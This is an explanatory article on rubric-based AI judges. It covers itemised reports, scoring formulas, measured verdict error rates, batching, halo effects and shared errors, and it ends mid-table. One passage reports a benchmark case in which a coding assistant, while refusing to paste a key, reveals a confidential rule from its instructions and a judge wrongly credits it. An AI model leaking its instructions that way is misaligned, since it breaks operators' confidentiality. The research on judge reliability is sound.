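# Auditability of criterion-level verdicts from AI judges

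## AI judges, rubrics and itemised reports

An AI judge is a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that grades a piece of text, called the output. The output might be a chatbot's reply to a medical question, an AI agent's research report or a student's exam essay. Companies use AI judges to compare models and to train new ones, and universities have started to try them on student work.

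Some AI judges give an output one overall grade, called a holistic score. Others use a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights, and return a criterion-level verdict on each, such as met or not met. An itemised report contains all the verdicts on one output, along with the quoted passages and written reasons behind them. It seems easier to check and challenge than a holistic score because a reader can dispute a single verdict. How far this is true in practice depends on how often the verdicts are wrong, how reliable the quotes and reasons are, and whether readers notice the mistakes.

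### Why a model does the grading

Many outputs need no judge because a program can check them, for example by comparing a sum with the right answer or running code against a set of tests. Most prose has no answer key. Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* that these metrics often miss qualities such as factual consistency and the development of an argument.

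That leaves human graders, who are slow, expensive and not always consistent. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors each marked the same set of essays without a common marking guide. Individual professors agreed only moderately with one another, with an intraclass correlation of .58, where 1 means perfect agreement. The mean of all 17 was far more reliable, at .96, but using 17 professors to grade an exam is impractical. On a more recent German mock exam, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

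The other reason is volume. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for rubric grading and tests it on a benchmark (a standard test set) of 65 research questions with 931 criteria in total, which is small by current standards. Two judges graded three AI systems on every criterion, producing 5,586 separate verdicts.

### The parts of an entry

In holistic scoring, the judge reads the question and the output and returns one number, say from 1 to 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two more detailed formats. An analytic rubric has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, each with its own score. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides only whether the output meets it. Most of the recent rubric benchmarks use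 one of these two formats.

A full entry in an itemised report has four parts:

- the criterion, which states something the output should or should not do;
- the verdict, the judge's decision on that criterion;
- the evidence quote, the passage of the output that the judge cites for the verdict;
- the rationale, the judge's written reason.

Real systems include these parts to different degrees. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives the question, the output and one criterion, writes a short critique, returns true or false, and then repeats the process for the next criterion. Autorubric's judge can answer MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, and adds a sentence or two that should cite evidence, so the quote and rationale share one field. RULERS (Hong and colleagues) has a three-step verdict (absent,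 partly present, clearly present) and a separate field for evidence, which software checks against the graded text where it can.

Rao and Callison-Burch give one reason to use a separate model call for each criterion instead of one call for them all, which is the halo effect, where a grader's general impression tends to colour every particular judgement. Separate verdicts also let a developer measure how well a judge does on each criterion. The developer can then discover that a judge is dependable on factual accuracy but poor at spotting long-windedness, which an overall score would not reveal. This method requires one model call per criterion for each judge.

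None of this makes itemised reports better for ranking answers. Nagl discusses an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys graded answers at three known levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of .91. The correlation for their rubric scores was only .15. The experimenters had produced the three levels by prompting a model, which raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, and this probably favoured the pairwise method. Still, the argument for itemised reports has to rest mainly on what readers can do with them afterwards, such as contesting the judge's reasons, which are missing from a preference between two answers.

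### The total score

Most systems also boil the verdicts down to a number. The usual formula, as Zhang and colleagues state it, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the criterion applies to the output and 0 if it does not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an output scores 1 when it has every listed merit and none of the listed faults. Enough faults can make the total negative, so Autorubric limits the result to between 0 and 1. Language models make mistakes when adding numbers, so Nagl recommends calculating the sum with ordinary code.

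The formula has variants. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) word each fault as something to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation"), give it a positive weight, and divide by the sum of all the weights. The judge for Step-DeepResearch, a system that writes long research reports, has three possible verdicts. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), its developers convert these to two before adding up the score, on the principle that a partly satisfied requirement earns no reward.

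### A worked example

Suppose the parent of a feverish two-month-old asks a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot replies: "Please call your doctor today. At this age, a temperature of 38 °C or more needs a same-day check. While you wait, you can give 2.5 ml of infant paracetamol." (The example is invented, and its medical details are there for illustration, not as guidance.) The rubric has five criteria, and an AI judge returns this report:

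| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Evidence quote | Rationale | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges same-day care | +5 | applies | "Please call your doctor today" | Clear instruction to seek care the same day | applies |
| Gives the fever threshold | +2 | applies | "38 °C or more" | Names the temperature | applies |
| Asks about feeding | +1 | does not apply | none | No question about feeding | does not apply |
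| Uses plain language | +1 | applies | "needs a same-day check" | Short sentences, no jargon | applies |
| Gives a dose without asking the baby's weight | −3 | does not apply | none | No dosing advice in the reply | applies |

The positive weights add up to 9. By the judge's verdicts, the reply earns 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points, for a total score of 8/9 = 0.89. But the last verdict is wrong, because the reply gives a dose without asking about the baby's weight. Correcting that verdict lowers the sum to 8 − 3 = 5 and the total score to 5/9 = 0.56.

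Someone who sees only 0.89 cannot find the mistake. They would probably infer a good reply with one small omission, which is what the judge's verdicts describe. Even a correct total would explain little, because five yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 32 ways and the formula produces only 13 possible totals. A score of 0.56 could belong to this reply, or to one that urges same-day care, does nothing else on the list and gives no dose.

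The reader of the report has a much easier job. The last row contains the rationale "No dosing advice in the reply", the third sentence of the reply contains "2.5 ml", and the two cannot both stand. The reader also knows what the mistake cost, because reversing a verdict moves the total by that criterion's weight over 9, here a third of the scale. (Under the convention of Gunjal and colleagues, with the fault reworded as a merit worth 3 points and a denominator of 12, the same slip would turn a correct 0.67 into 0.92.)

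The example shows two limits of itemised reports. First, the wrong row has no evidence quote, because the judge's mistake was to find nothing. A reviewer who looked up only the quoted passages would confirm all three and never reach the dose. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to read the reply itself, which is easy with three sentences but harder with thirty pages. Second, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes, an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". If the fifth row were deleted, every verdict in the report would be right and 0.89 would be the correct total, even though the reply to the parent would be unchanged.

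### From exam marking to AI benchmarks

Rubrics come from education. In analytic marking, an examiner breaks the expected answer into parts and decides in advance what each is worth, whereas a holistic marker grades the script as a whole. The evidence that analytic marking helps human graders is reasonably good. Nagl cites research in which rubrics raised agreement between graders, especially when the rubric fitted the specific task and the graders had training or sample answers. On one German mock exam in public law, grades spread over 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 points among those with one.

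Even with a shared rubric, graders differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently. Organisers of high-stakes exams therefore add further checks. They have graders calibrate on common scripts, slip in hidden scripts with known scores to catch drifting standards, and have a second grader mark independently. Developers of AI judges adopted rubrics more readily than these checks. Rao and Callison-Burch complain that AI grading has yet to draw systematically on decades of work on rubric design and consistency between graders.

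According to Chen and colleagues, AI evaluation relied mostly on holistic scores and simple preferences until about 2023. Large expert-written rubrics appeared in 2025. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues. PRBench drew on 182 legal and financial professionals. PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, splits the job into 8,316 items that can be graded separately. The roughly 2,500 criteria of ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work.

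Benchmarks from 2026 extend further into professional work. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 queries from clinicians and a physician-developed rubric for each case. It also includes PhysicianBench, where an AI agent works in a simulated patient-record system and must pass both rubric grading and a check of the records by a program. Harvey LAB, which *The Coverage Selection Gap* uses for its experiments, has more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with a hand-written rubric. In finance, BIGFINANCEBENCH has 15,656 criteria for 928 tasks.

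### Rubrics as a training signal

The same verdicts can train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. For open-ended tasks, the reward used to be a single score from a separate model trained on human preferences. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues replaced that score with rubric grading. For each medical or scientific prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and an AI judge graded them against the criteria. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose judge gave a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric.

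In one version, the judge decided each criterion separately and code computed the weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating. The second version trained the stronger model overall, and the 35.9% figure comes from it. A rubric can therefore improve a grade without leaving an itemised report for a reviewer to inspect. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that separate verdicts are easier to interpret and leave the choice to the practitioner.

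Large developers took up the general idea within months. DeepSeek-AI (2025) report in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that a judge with a separate rubric for each prompt provides the reward for general tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for the successor, the developers dropped conventional single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, and the model in training now does the rubric-guided judging itself. Training on written criteria is older. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credit Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide the feedback one AI gives another.

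Training also produces more verdicts than people can read. If each criterion gets its own verdict, judging 16 answers on 7 to 20 criteria produces 112 to 320 verdicts for a single prompt. One pass through the 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues collected would produce at least 2.2 million. Instead of a person reading them, a program reduces each set to its total, which goes to the training procedure.

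## What makes a verdict auditable

Nobody reads most of the verdicts in a training run, but someone may want to check a verdict that determines a student's grade or which model a hospital buys. The usual claim for itemised reports is that they are auditable, meaning that they allow such checks. Nagl defines a grade as auditable when someone can check the standard, its application to each script, and the final decision.

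In the report on the feverish baby, a reader can check the standard, its application and the final decision. For the last row, the standard is the criterion "Gives a dose without asking the baby's weight", which carries a penalty of 3 points, and the application is the judge's finding that the criterion does not apply. The final decision is the total of 0.89 and whatever a developer does with it.

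*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines the auditability of AI systems in general as the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. The evaluation must be independent because a judge's own assurance that it followed the rubric does not verify that it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI agents that send emails and delete files, gives three possible results of a check: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. It also proves that one missing field can leave a rule undecidable however much else the log contains. Likewise, if a grading record omits the rubric version, a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict cannot tell whether the judge erred or somebody has since reworded the criterion.

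A single verdict is auditable if someone other than the judge can use the stored record to decide whether the verdict is right under the criterion and to trace its effect on the grade. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that an auditable system can still be slow and expensive to verify.

Hong and colleagues use a much narrower measure, the share of cited evidence items that pass their verification rule. A verbatim quote passes, roughly, if the words appear where the judge said they were. The fever report would score 100% on this measure even though its dose verdict is wrong.

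### Accuracy, repeatability, agreement and explanation

An auditable verdict can be wrong, as the dose verdict is. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) likewise ties the auditability of its own system to what a reviewer can examine, "not to a guarantee of correctness". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects real examples of wrong verdicts. In one, an answer described GitHub's filters for public-code matches, and the judge failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary mitigation measure. Anyone who compares that reason with the criterion can see that the judge added a requirement. A bare score of 0.56 for the reply to the parent would be exactly right, but nobody could confirm that from the number alone.

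Repeatability means getting the same verdict on another run. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, imagine an AI judge that measures nothing except essay length. Its scores would be highly reproducible, and a reader would have no stated standard to check them against. (Both authors work for No More Marking, a company that assesses school writing by having judges compare pairs of essays.)

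Even when a criterion is clear, a judge can repeat the same verdict but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran judges repeatedly on text from two human-resources applications. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but on word limits as few as 19% of the justifications matched the most common one, because the judge kept producing different counts. Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts were most repeatable when the judge wrote no critique, which is also the format that leaves a reviewer the least to check. Conversely, a judge whose verdict changes between runs can still leave a record each time that a reviewer can check.

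Agreement with human graders is also different from auditability. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that their AI judges and human judges pick the same piece of children's writing as the better one 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. A pupil can't learn from these figures why one story lost. Conversely, if a judge denies the fever reply its plain-language point because of the word "paracetamol", most human graders would disagree with the verdict, but they would know which reason they were rejecting. Nagl also warns that correlation, the usual measure of agreement, can miss errors, because a judge whose grades are all three points too high still correlates perfectly with the humans.

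Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. The verdict "The reply lacks warmth" is easy to understand, but if no criterion mentions warmth, there is nothing to check it against. A program's word count can be audited even if the program gives no explanation, because anyone can recount the words.

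### The argument in six premises

The claim that itemised reports make checking AI grading less work and more reliable depends on six premises, any of which could be false, so a definition alone cannot establish it.

1. A reviewer can check one verdict without regrading the whole output. This fails for criteria whose verdicts depend on the entire text or on other verdicts.
2. Checking costs less than regrading. A timed trial would refute this if reviewers spent as long on the itemised report as fresh graders spent on the output, for the same quality of result.
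3. Reviewers who check usually notice errors. Experimenters can plant wrong verdicts to find out. A low catch rate would sink the premise, and so would a catch rate no higher than the false-alarm rate.
4. The reasons that reviewers check are the ones that produced the grade. It is false if the verdict stays the same when the facts in the rationale change, or moves with something the rationale never mentions.
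5. When a reviewer finds an error, the grade changes. The counterexample would be a scoring procedure, or an institution, that absorbs the correction.
6. A clean check is evidence about the verdicts nobody checked. This breaks down if errors cluster where reviewers did not look.

Which premises need to hold depends on how people use the verdicts. A student disputing one verdict does not need to know how the judge reached it, because "No dosing advice" is wrong if the reply contains a dose. A reviewer who reads the rationale instead of the output needs the rationale to be the real reason for the verdict. Someone who checks a few hundred sampled verdicts and trusts the rest relies mainly on the last premise.

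Some of these premises already have counterexamples. Nagl describes a law exam in which the answer to question A decides whether step B arises. A candidate who gives a defensible "no" to A has no reason to address B. A reviewer who looks only at the verdict on B finds nothing about it in the script and wrongly agrees with "not met". Marking B as not applicable still leaves open how to calculate the total. If A is worth four points and B six, scoring out of ten penalises the candidate, while scoring out of four can give full marks for a shorter answer.

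A result from Zhang and colleagues challenges the premise about reasons. They varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after the verdict, then had a second model assess whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written afterwards matched better in seven of eight settings. But those critiques came too late to shape the verdict, so a good match is weak evidence that a critique produced the verdict.

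Whether correcting a verdict changes the grade depends on how the grade is calculated. Under the weighted sum, reversing any verdict with a non-zero weight changes the total, though perhaps not enough to cross a pass mark. RULERS, the system of Hong and colleagues, averages checklist decisions into trait scores, rounds them, and passes them through a statistical model fitted to human grades, so rounding can remove the effect of a correction. Suppose six items, each worth 0 to 2, determine a trait score from 1 to 6. A sum of 8 converts to 4.33 and a sum of 7 to 3.92. If a reviewer corrected an error by lowering one item by a point, taking the sum from 8 to 7, the rounded trait score would still be 4.

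A judge's verdicts on checked cases can be a poor guide to its verdicts on unchecked ones. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four AI judges to find answers that cited superseded internet standards. The judges saw a summary of both the old and the new document and, in some runs, a line from a record of which standards had replaced which. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements, so that the record listed those old standards as still in force. On these 24 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9, though each had caught 23 with only the documents. A reviewer who happened to sample only cases the record still covered would see a near-perfect judge.

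A second automatic judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automatic grader and describes them in its subtitle as "Wrong in the Same Places".

### Four hard cases

Suppose the judge correctly finds that the reply to the parent gives the fever threshold, but quotes "Please call your doctor today" as evidence. A reader can still confirm the verdict because "38 °C" is in the next sentence. If the judge made the same mistake with a thirty-page output, the reviewer would have to read the whole output to find the passage. Nagl treats an invalid quote as a fault in the grading system that should lead to a rerun, an abstention or a human decision, but never to the candidate losing points.

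A correct verdict reached for a bad reason is also weak evidence that the judge's next verdict will be correct. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues found that an open model flagged almost every old citation, even in answers about dates before the replacement document existed. It caught the outdated citations because it flagged old documents in general. They therefore count a catch only if the judge names the right document and gives replacement as the reason.

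Verdicts on criteria about the whole text are harder to audit. For a factual claim or a grammar error, RULERS requires a sentence as evidence. For coherence it requires a paragraph with a supporting quote, and for tone or overall flow a short diagnosis with representative passages. If no short quote can justify a criterion, it assigns that criterion lower confidence or flags it for human review. When Hong and colleagues converted a rubric for student essays into 20 checklist items, an average of seven needed the whole-document treatment. An auditor must read the entire essay to confirm that it never loses focus, although one paragraph can be enough to show that it does. A verdict that the essay stays focused is auditable under the definition, but checking it amounts to regrading that criterion.

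Auditability depends on the reviewer's expertise as well as on the record, although a fuller record can narrow the gap between lay and expert reviewers. The parent can find "38 °C or more" in the reply without knowing whether that is the right threshold for a two-month-old, which a paediatrician would know. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines essays written for a mock Thai bar exam. The exam's model answers name the decisive sections of the law, so a lay reader could check whether a candidate cited them, but it still takes a lawyer to decide whether the reasoning is "good" or only "acceptable".

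The same study shows how reviewers can read one standard differently. Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded 15 answers under the official regulation. On two of the three questions the examiners agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On the third, alpha was −0.34. Some candidates reached the right result on that question without citing the exception that decides the case, and the regulation does not settle how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

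No AI judge reproduced the strict reading. Agreement among three leading judges across all 15 answers had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The sample is small, but it shows how a panel of AI judges can look more dependable than the humans because it misses a defensible view. Each examiner's grade may follow from that examiner's reading, but there is no single standard to check it against. Rechecking the verdicts will not supply one, so somebody has to amend the regulation.

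### The case for overall judgement

A long tradition in educational assessment holds that complex work does not divide neatly into criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that experienced readers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force or strategic judgement, which they find hard to list in advance. It adds that a rubric directs attention away from whatever its author left out. People are also better at judging which of two things is greater than at assigning either an absolute value, as the psychologist Thurstone observed in 1927. On this view, an overall or pairwise judgement may be more valid even though it offers less to check.

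In JudgmentBench, attorneys ordered legal answers far better by comparing pairs than by scoring with a rubric. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring. The rank correlations exaggerate the difference between individual judgements because they pool many judgements per task. Individual comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and individual rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

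Length explains part of the rest. The experimenters regenerated some answers so that the shorter one in a pair became the longer one, and estimated that about 66% of the preference advantage above chance was associated with length. This could be bias, or it could be because thorough legal work is longer. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so these rubrics detected few of the differences that the prompts had created. The result is strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

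Another finding in favour of overall judgement looks different up close. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested judges on questions that need several answers, where half the responses omitted about half of them. Judges that split the response into claims and checked each one were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than judges using an overall rubric. Chen and colleagues take this line of work as a sign that decomposition can make omissions harder to detect. But a list of the response's own claims contains no entry for what is missing. When the judge instead listed the claims in the reference answer and looked for each in the response, it beat the overall rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points. A rubric works more like this last design, since its criteria come from outside the response. (The labels were strict about completeness.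 On 60 responses that Zhang labelled more loosely, splitting the response came out ahead of the overall rubric.)

Nagl compares eight ways of grading legal answers against eight requirements: validity, reliability, reasons, credit for defensible alternatives, robustness to manipulation, scale, usefulness as feedback, and examiner control. For each method, the table lists the requirements on which Nagl finds that the evidence is unfavorable or finds no test.

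| Grading method | Evidence against | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no rubric | reliability, reasons, scale, feedback | |
| Human, analytic rubric | scale | |
| Closed formats, such as multiple choice | validity, reasons, alternatives, feedback | |
| Similarity to a reference text | validity, reasons, alternatives, robustness, feedback, examiner control | |
| AI judge with a reference answer | alternatives, robustness | |
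| AI judge with generic criteria | validity, robustness | alternatives |
| AI judge with a rubric for the task | robustness | alternatives |
| Pairwise comparison | reasons, feedback, examiner control | alternatives |

These ratings are one author's reading of uneven evidence, and Nagl, who works on rubric judges, warns against adding them up. Still, pairwise comparison does worst on the requirements closest to auditability. A bare preference gives no reasons, and it only ranks a script against others, so the resulting grade may not hold when the cohort changes. Nagl objects to bare preferences but not to comparison itself. On US law exams, a pairwise judge given the professor's rubric did as well as one that graded each script separately. Nobody has yet tested a judge that compares scripts with fixed sample answers and gives a reason for each criterion.

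Christodoulou and Wheadon reply that human markers may be black boxes too. They look for validity in patterns across many pupils. AI-judged scores rise with age along the expected curve, and scores from one session correlate with scores from the next. This is a reasonable way to test a method as a whole without inspecting individual verdicts, but it gives a pupil who disputes one grade no way to check it.

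Rubrics can also miss what an overall reading catches. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, an AI judge with the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. Nagl suggests a rubric could include an overall component, worth perhaps a tenth of the points, which the grader awards only with a written reason. A reviewer could check both the limit and the reason. But losing all of those points would still have left the Polish judgments with at least 75. For errors that serious, Nagl wants examiners to define in advance what should fail a script, though it is untested whether these three would have failed under such a rule.

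## How often criterion-level verdicts are wrong

An itemised report can mislead because the rubric omits something or because the judge misapplies a criterion. Several studies from 2026 measured how often judges misapply criteria by comparing individual verdicts with human labels. Under favourable conditions, the best judge contradicted the labels on about one verdict in twenty. On specialist material, a judge contradicted experts on more than one verdict in four.

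### Measured error rates

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* presents RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 labelled criteria. Some apply to deep research reports, which an AI agent writes after searching for sources, and the rest to transcripts of agents working on software. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested four judges against expert labels from ProfBench, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a person judge 600 criteria that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already judged. The person did not see the model's answers.

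| Outputs graded | Judge | Verdicts | Reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research reports (RuVerBench) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,615 | Human, with disagreements rechecked | 94.7% balanced accuracy |
| Coding transcripts (RuVerBench) | GPT-5.4 | 843 | Human, with disagreements rechecked | 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| Professional tasks (ProfBench) | GPT-5 mini | over 3,400 | Experts | kappa 0.58, F1 0.80 |
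| A subset of the ProfBench criteria | GPT-5 mini | 367 | Experts | 72.5% agreement |
| General prompts | GPT-4o | 600 | One person | 90.9% weighted agreement |
| General prompts | Qwen3-8B | 12,504 | GPT-4o | 88.8% weighted agreement |

The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as not met. In the coding transcripts, 698 of the 843 criteria are met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). F1 combines how often the judge's "met" verdicts are right with how many of the met criteria it finds.

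The RuVerBench rows show the best of 18 judges on each task. Two groups of people labelled every criterion separately. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, and the developers then rechecked the rest. Against the final labels, the two groups averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding, so the best judges were about as accurate as the people. On coding, though, the hired annotators scored 94.8, well ahead of GPT-5.4, while the developers' own group scored 86.2. These error rates are for unusually clear criteria, because the developers had removed about 6% of the original ones as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A working rubric would still contain such criteria.

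ProfBench is harder. With the same prompt, all four judges had kappas between 0.56 and 0.58, so using a larger model did not help. On the 367-criterion subset, GPT-5 mini disagreed with the experts on 27.5% of verdicts. Its kappa there was 0.46, which suggests that the subset was harder than the full set. People without the relevant expertise relabelled the same subset and disagreed with the experts more often, on 36% of criteria. A lay reviewer who overrules the judge on material like this may well be wrong.

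GPT-5 mini's verdicts were also very stable, matching on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Rerunning it would therefore reproduce most of its disagreements with the experts.

Other cheap judges perform similarly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on outputs with human labels. The three models matched the labels 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria for medical replies and chemistry answers.

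The 90.9% agreement in the GPT-4o audit is weighted by points. Each answer had two hard criteria worth 3 points each, for firm requirements, and four soft criteria worth 1 point each, for qualities such as clarity. The 100 answers were therefore worth 1,000 points in total, and the person and GPT-4o disagreed on verdicts worth about 91 of them. If every disagreement had been on a soft criterion, 91 of the 600 verdicts would have been wrong, for an unweighted agreement of 85%. Xie and colleagues report lower agreement on soft criteria, so the unweighted figure must lie between 85% and 90.9%.

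The last row of the table measures agreement with another model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, disagreed with GPT-4o on 11.2% of the weighted verdicts, and the person disagreed with GPT-4o on 9.1%. If those disagreements never fell on the same verdicts, Qwen3-8B would disagree with the person on 20.3%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would disagree with the person on only 2.1%, because two graders who both reject a yes-or-no verdict agree with each other. So 88.8% agreement with GPT-4o could mean anywhere from about 80% to 98% agreement with the person, even if the audited sample is representative.

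Small error rates per verdict also add up over a report. If errors were independent, 40% of ten-criterion reports would contain at least one wrong verdict at a 5% error rate, and 65% would at a 10% rate. When errors cluster, fewer reports contain errors, but those that do have more of them, which also changes how many verdicts a spot-check needs.

### False "met" and false "not met"

RuVerBench reports two common causes of error, based on a reading of leading models' wrong verdicts. Some judges accept partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, which produces a false "met". For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked the criterion as met because the report's stated period was 2019–2023, but missed older evidence in the report. Other judges add requirements that the criterion does not contain, which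 produces a false "not met", as in the example about GitHub's filters.

The same model can be strict on one task and permissive on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A reviewer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and correct for it on another.

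How often each type of verdict is wrong also depends on how many criteria are truly met. Suppose a judge gets 10% of the met criteria and 10% of the unmet criteria wrong. On the coding set, which has 698 met and 145 unmet criteria, it would produce about 70 false "not met" verdicts and 15 false "met" verdicts. About a third of its 200 or so "not met" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 2% of its "met" verdicts. On the research set, where 984 of 1,615 criteria are unmet, the same judge would be wrong on 15% of its "met" verdicts and 7% of its "not met" verdicts. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find more errors by checking the "not met" verdicts first on the coding set and the "met" verdicts first on the research set.

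Consistent leniency or strictness in a judge shifts the total score, unlike scattered mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues had three judges grade the same medical answers against the same physician-written criteria. The average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. At most one of those averages can be right. All three judges still agreed on which of two trained models was better, so a ranking can stay the same even when bias makes the scores unreliable.

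### Several criteria in one call

Developers often batch criteria, putting several in one call to save money. RuVerBench tested batching with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, it changed accuracy by small and mixed amounts. On coding transcripts, it lowered accuracy substantially. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points of balanced accuracy with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two.

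The exact sizes of these losses are doubtful. A fifth of the coding set contains only about 29 unmet criteria, spread over four equally weighted categories, so a few verdicts can move the score by several points. One model gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four, which looks like noise. But every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, so the evidence that putting this many in one call lowers accuracy is fairly convincing.

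Judging several criteria in one call may do little harm when the outputs are short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the main results held whether the language models judged one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Most of the outputs were short essays and chat replies, but the coding transcripts averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model judging a long transcript has to find scattered evidence for every criterion in the call.

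Batching also allows a halo effect, since the judge forms its verdicts together. The effect can still occur with separate calls, because each call contains the whole output. RuVerBench includes a simplified version of a real case in which a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refuses, but in doing so reveals a confidential rule from its instructions. The criterion asks whether the assistant kept its instructions private, and the judge answers yes because it "refused to reveal secrets", crediting the assistant for good behaviour that the criterion was not about.

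GPT-5.4 Mini made a similar mistake in the Thai bar exam study. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that, in its justifications, it described a candidate's reasoning as wrong or incomplete and noted that the final answer was correct, but then assigned the tier for a correct answer with good reasoning.

It is harder to say how common this halo effect is. In HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. A halo effect could explain that, but so could the fact that wrong answers are rarely helpful. A cleaner test would change one quality of an output and count how many verdicts on unrelated criteria also changed.

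### Errors that judges share

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask again. If one call returns the right verdict with probability $p$, the majority of three independent calls is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For a criterion with $p = 0.8$ this gives 0.90, so voting improves accuracy. For one with $p = 0.3$ it gives 0.22, so voting makes the judge wrong more often. RuVerBench reports both effects for GPT-OSS-120B on coding transcripts. On about 80% of the criteria the judge was usually right, and voting brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the other 20% it was usually wrong, and its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

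A different model might catch the first one's errors, but only if it errs on different verdicts. Suppose two judges each make 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and a reviewer looks only at the verdicts on which they disagree.

| | Independent errors | Second judge repeats 80 of the first judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the reviewer looks at | 180 | 40 |
| First judge's errors among them | 90 | 20 |
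| Verdicts on which the judges agree | 820 | 960 |
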